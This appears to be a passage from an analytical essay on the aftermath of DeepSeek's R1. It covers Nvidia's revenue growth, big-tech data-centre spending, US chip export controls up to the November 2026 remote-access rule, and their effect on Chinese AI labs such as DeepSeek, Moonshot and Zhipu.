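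Taboga calls the growth in Nvidia's sales since R1 "Jevons paradox in practice", which goes a little too far. In the paradox, greater efficiency causes greater consumption, but models also became much more capable over the same period, and people would have used better models more even at the old prices. OpenRouter's traffic grew about 110-fold between January 2025 and July 2026, much more than prices can have fallen, but some of that growth came from developers discovering OpenRouter. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to estimate how strongly usage responds to price. The investors' argument still fails, because its fourth step was about the total amount of AI that companies would train and sell, regardless of why that amount grew.

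### What the buyers spent

A week after the crash, Alphabet said it would spend $75 billion on capital projects in 2025. It spent $91 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Alphabet plots massive CapEx increase for 2026*. Two weeks after Hassabis spoke in Davos, the company said it would spend up to $185 billion in 2026. Analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026).

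*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the data-centre plans of Alphabet and its three largest rivals. The table compares those plans with the companies' own accounts for 2025.

| Company | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, early in the year | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $131 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
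| Microsoft | about $118 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | about $410 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, puts Alphabet's share of that at $300 billion, four times the spending plan that seemed bold just after the crash.

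Only part of this money buys accelerators. Alphabet spent about 35% of its third-quarter technical investment on data centres and the rest on servers and networking equipment, and many of its servers contain accelerators that Google designed itself. Nvidia's revenue more directly measures what the investors were worried about.

Nvidia's financial year happened to begin on 27 January 2025, the day of the crash. For the quarter that started that day, NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $44.1 billion, 12% more than in the quarter before. A year later, NVIDIA (2026) reported $81.6 billion, and in November NVIDIA announced the latest figure:

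| Quarter ending | Revenue |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | $39 billion |
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

When Hassabis called the reaction excessive, Nvidia's latest reported quarterly revenue was $57.0 billion, for the quarter ending in October 2025. That was about 45% more than in the last quarter before the crash, and revenue has since doubled. The October 2026 figure comes from a press release, and Nvidia has delayed the full accounts, but only a very large error would change the upward trend.

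Revenue can also rise because a company charges more for each chip, but that would hardly help the investors' case, since buyers don't usually pay more for something they need less. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the latest quarter, up from 73.4% a year before, so its customers are still paying about four times what the chips cost to make.

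### Whether the spending proves a need

These figures show that companies wanted more chips, but not that they needed them. Each company may be buying mainly because the others are. If Google's managers believe that falling behind OpenAI would ruin their search business, they will keep spending even when they expect a poor return, and so will their competitors. The total would then partly reflect how much the companies fear one another. Google, which employs Hassabis, is one of these buyers, and a company that predicts rising demand for chips can help make its prediction come true by buying them.

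The four companies also have much less cash left after capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that this free cash flow was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of the cash its business generated, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the same period. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when it published those results.

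But customers are paying for much of this capacity. Gerut reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, at a profit margin of 36.2%. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, described Alphabet's trouble as "a ‘how do we pay for it’ problem not a ‘nobody wants it’ problem". Microsoft lowered its plan for 2026 by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

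But cloud revenue is imperfect evidence because the cloud companies own stakes in some of their biggest customers. Taboga names Amazon and Alphabet as investors in Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft as investors in OpenAI. When an AI company uses an investor's money to rent that investor's computers, the investor records revenue, but nobody outside those two companies has yet shown that the product is worth the cost.

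Meta told investors in October that its AI system Muse takes a great deal of computing to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Roughly this kind of improvement frightened Nvidia's shareholders in January 2025. But Meta raised the low end of its spending plan by $5 billion at the same time, because it is counting on lower running costs to make heavy use profitable.

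The boom may still end badly, and people who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 could then say that the industry was spending too much, as *Barron's* had warned. But the fear that day was that cheap models would lead companies to stop buying chips, and nearly two years later they are buying more than ever. Hassabis was right about chip demand when he spoke, and the evidence since then has strengthened his case.

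### When the H800 was legal

DeepSeek made R1 with Nvidia's H800, which was inferior to the H100 in only one important way, the speed of its links to other chips. This matters because the case against export controls starts from the idea that the controls had forced inferior chips on DeepSeek. Under the American rules of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links, which was capped at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia reduced the links to 400 gigabytes a second in the H800 and left the H100's speed at the kind of arithmetic used in AI unchanged.

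Nvidia introduced the H800 in March 2023. On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department published new rules that dropped the limit on links between chips, and six days later it told Nvidia that the rules applied to the H800 immediately. Nvidia could therefore sell the H800 to China legally for about seven months.

The 2023 rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H800 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The new limit for data-centre chips was 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400. The H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H800 at arithmetic but has more memory, so it is better suited to answering users' questions than to training.

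The rules restricted sales, not use, so a company that already had H800s could keep them. DeepSeek trained V3 on its H800s in 2024, after the rules had barred Nvidia from selling it more. R1 therefore shows that a capable team could build a strong model with chips that American officials had already judged too good to sell to China. It gives little evidence of what the same team could do without them.

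### DeepSeek's other chips

In the supplement to its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them to prepare for its experiments. High-Flyer had bought its A100s before the first export controls. Of the newer chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate, Nvidia was free to sell H20s to China until April 2025 but was never free to sell H100s there.

American authorities investigated whether DeepSeek had evaded the controls by buying chips through Singapore, according to Sun and Mackenzie. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, a newer generation that was also barred from China. The officials published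 no evidence for either claim, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in its answer.

If the officials are right, the controls failed to keep advanced chips from DeepSeek. That would also weaken the claim that DeepSeek had shown such chips to be unnecessary, because the company would have gone to considerable trouble to get them.

### Whether the controls spurred efficiency or had yet to bite

Critics of the controls argue, with some justification, that scarcity forced DeepSeek's engineers to be more efficient. They wrote special software to get around the H800's slow links, which they would have had less reason to do with H100s. V3 also took less than a tenth of the computing estimated for GPT-4o, a comparable model that OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

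A rough calculation shows how impressive that was. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls fourfold every year, which was Amodei's guess. A laboratory with one *k*th of the leader's computing then has to wait

log *k* / log 4 years

before it can match the leader's model. With half the computing (*k* = 2) the wait is six months, and with a tenth it is about 20 months. DeepSeek needed only seven. So either its engineers were well ahead of the trend, or OpenAI had been wasteful, perhaps because it had no shortage of chips to make it careful.

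Supporters of the controls, including Amodei in his January 2025 essay, reply that the controls had not yet taken effect. He thought DeepSeek had bought some of its chips before they were banned, that others were still legal, and that smugglers had probably supplied the rest. A stock of chips lasts for years, so a ban on new sales hurts most when a company needs a bigger cluster for its next model or has to replace old hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, evidently expected the ban to hurt, since he told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

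DeepSeek may have become more efficient because of the export controls and still have been held back by them. It also published its methods, so American companies could apply them to far larger clusters. If one side has ten times as many chips and both sides learn to get four times as much from each, the first side still has ten times the computing power. Greater efficiency cancels the effect of the controls only if Chinese laboratories find better methods and keep them secret, or if the uses that worry the American government require only a fixed level of ability.

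The two accounts lead to different predictions, however. If efficiency could replace chips, Chinese companies should have lost interest in restricted ones after R1 and released their later models on time.

### DeepSeek after R1

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, after R1's success. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on them but ran into persistent technical problems. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it could not complete a successful training run, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. According to the newspaper's sources, these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed the model's planned release in May.

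That account relies on anonymous sources, and the same report said that preparing data had also taken longer than expected. Another report that summer, in The Information, said Liang had held the model back because he was dissatisfied with its performance. But in its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek itself wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less computing to train it, and that the company planned to use more.

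DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and adapted it to run on Huawei's chips. It warned at the time that a shortage of high-end computing limited how many requests it could serve with the larger version, and said it expected to cut the price once Huawei shipped more systems later that year. Huawei's chips are therefore a partial substitute for Nvidia's, because they can run a finished model for users, but the one detailed account of an attempt to train a leading DeepSeek model on them describes a failure. Taboga thinks Chinese chipmakers could put pressure on American suppliers if they became credible competitors at scale. In that case, the export controls would have helped the Chinese companies by removing Nvidia from their home market.

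### Changes in American policy

The effect of the controls is hard to judge, partly because the American government kept changing them. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the American government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

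In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the United States taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so it is much better than anything Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China since 2023. The Commerce Department published the terms in January 2026, a week before Hassabis spoke in Davos.

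Permission to sell has not meant large or dependable sales. In November 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter, excluding data-centre computing revenue from China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

### Moonshot's shortage and the use of foreign data centres

In July 2026, Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity, according to Taboga. He takes this as proof that a strong model is not a complete product without the computing power to run it. The pause is weaker evidence about export controls, because any company can run out of capacity in the week of a hit product, and American companies have had to ration popular models too. But K3 is also slow, which fits a company short of good chips.

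K3 is also the best argument on the other side. Nearly four years after the first controls, a Chinese company trained a model that ranked third in the world on a general index, and by December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind. If the controls were meant to keep Chinese laboratories from getting this close, they had failed by then.

But Chinese companies had not done this without advanced American chips, which they could rent in other countries. The rules restricted the shipment of chips to China, and a Chinese company that used a data centre in Malaysia over the internet did not import anything. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes this as a way to get access to Nvidia's processors, and cites people familiar with the matter who say that Moonshot depends on it. Chinese progress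 since R1 is therefore stronger evidence that the controls had a large gap than that chips had stopped mattering.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The American government tried to close that gap with a new rule on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule should prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

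"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. A Chinese company could no longer rent a cluster like that abroad unless the data centre's chips came with a licence.

The rule also counts data centres that are linked to share work as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between sites. It adds licence requirements for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The government is taking comments until 19 January, so it may still change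 the details.

The effects reported so far are mostly predictions. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the same report says the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies with stalled flagship models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the outlook in even stronger terms.

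Chips are only one cause of these delays. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times said that GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. Zhipu has also tried to do more with limited chips, much as DeepSeek did with the H800. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, it will support the view that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient.

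Even so, Moonshot's estimate is the clearest sign that advanced chips still matter, since it comes from one of the companies that have done most to close the gap. Its K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier when Moonshot released the weights. If every new Moonshot model started two months behind and no other Chinese company did better in between, six months between releases would give China an average lag of five months and a peak of eight. With a year between releases, the lag would average eight months and peak at fourteen, which is longer than the "year-plus" lead that Ruth Porat claimed for America in the week DeepSeek released R1.
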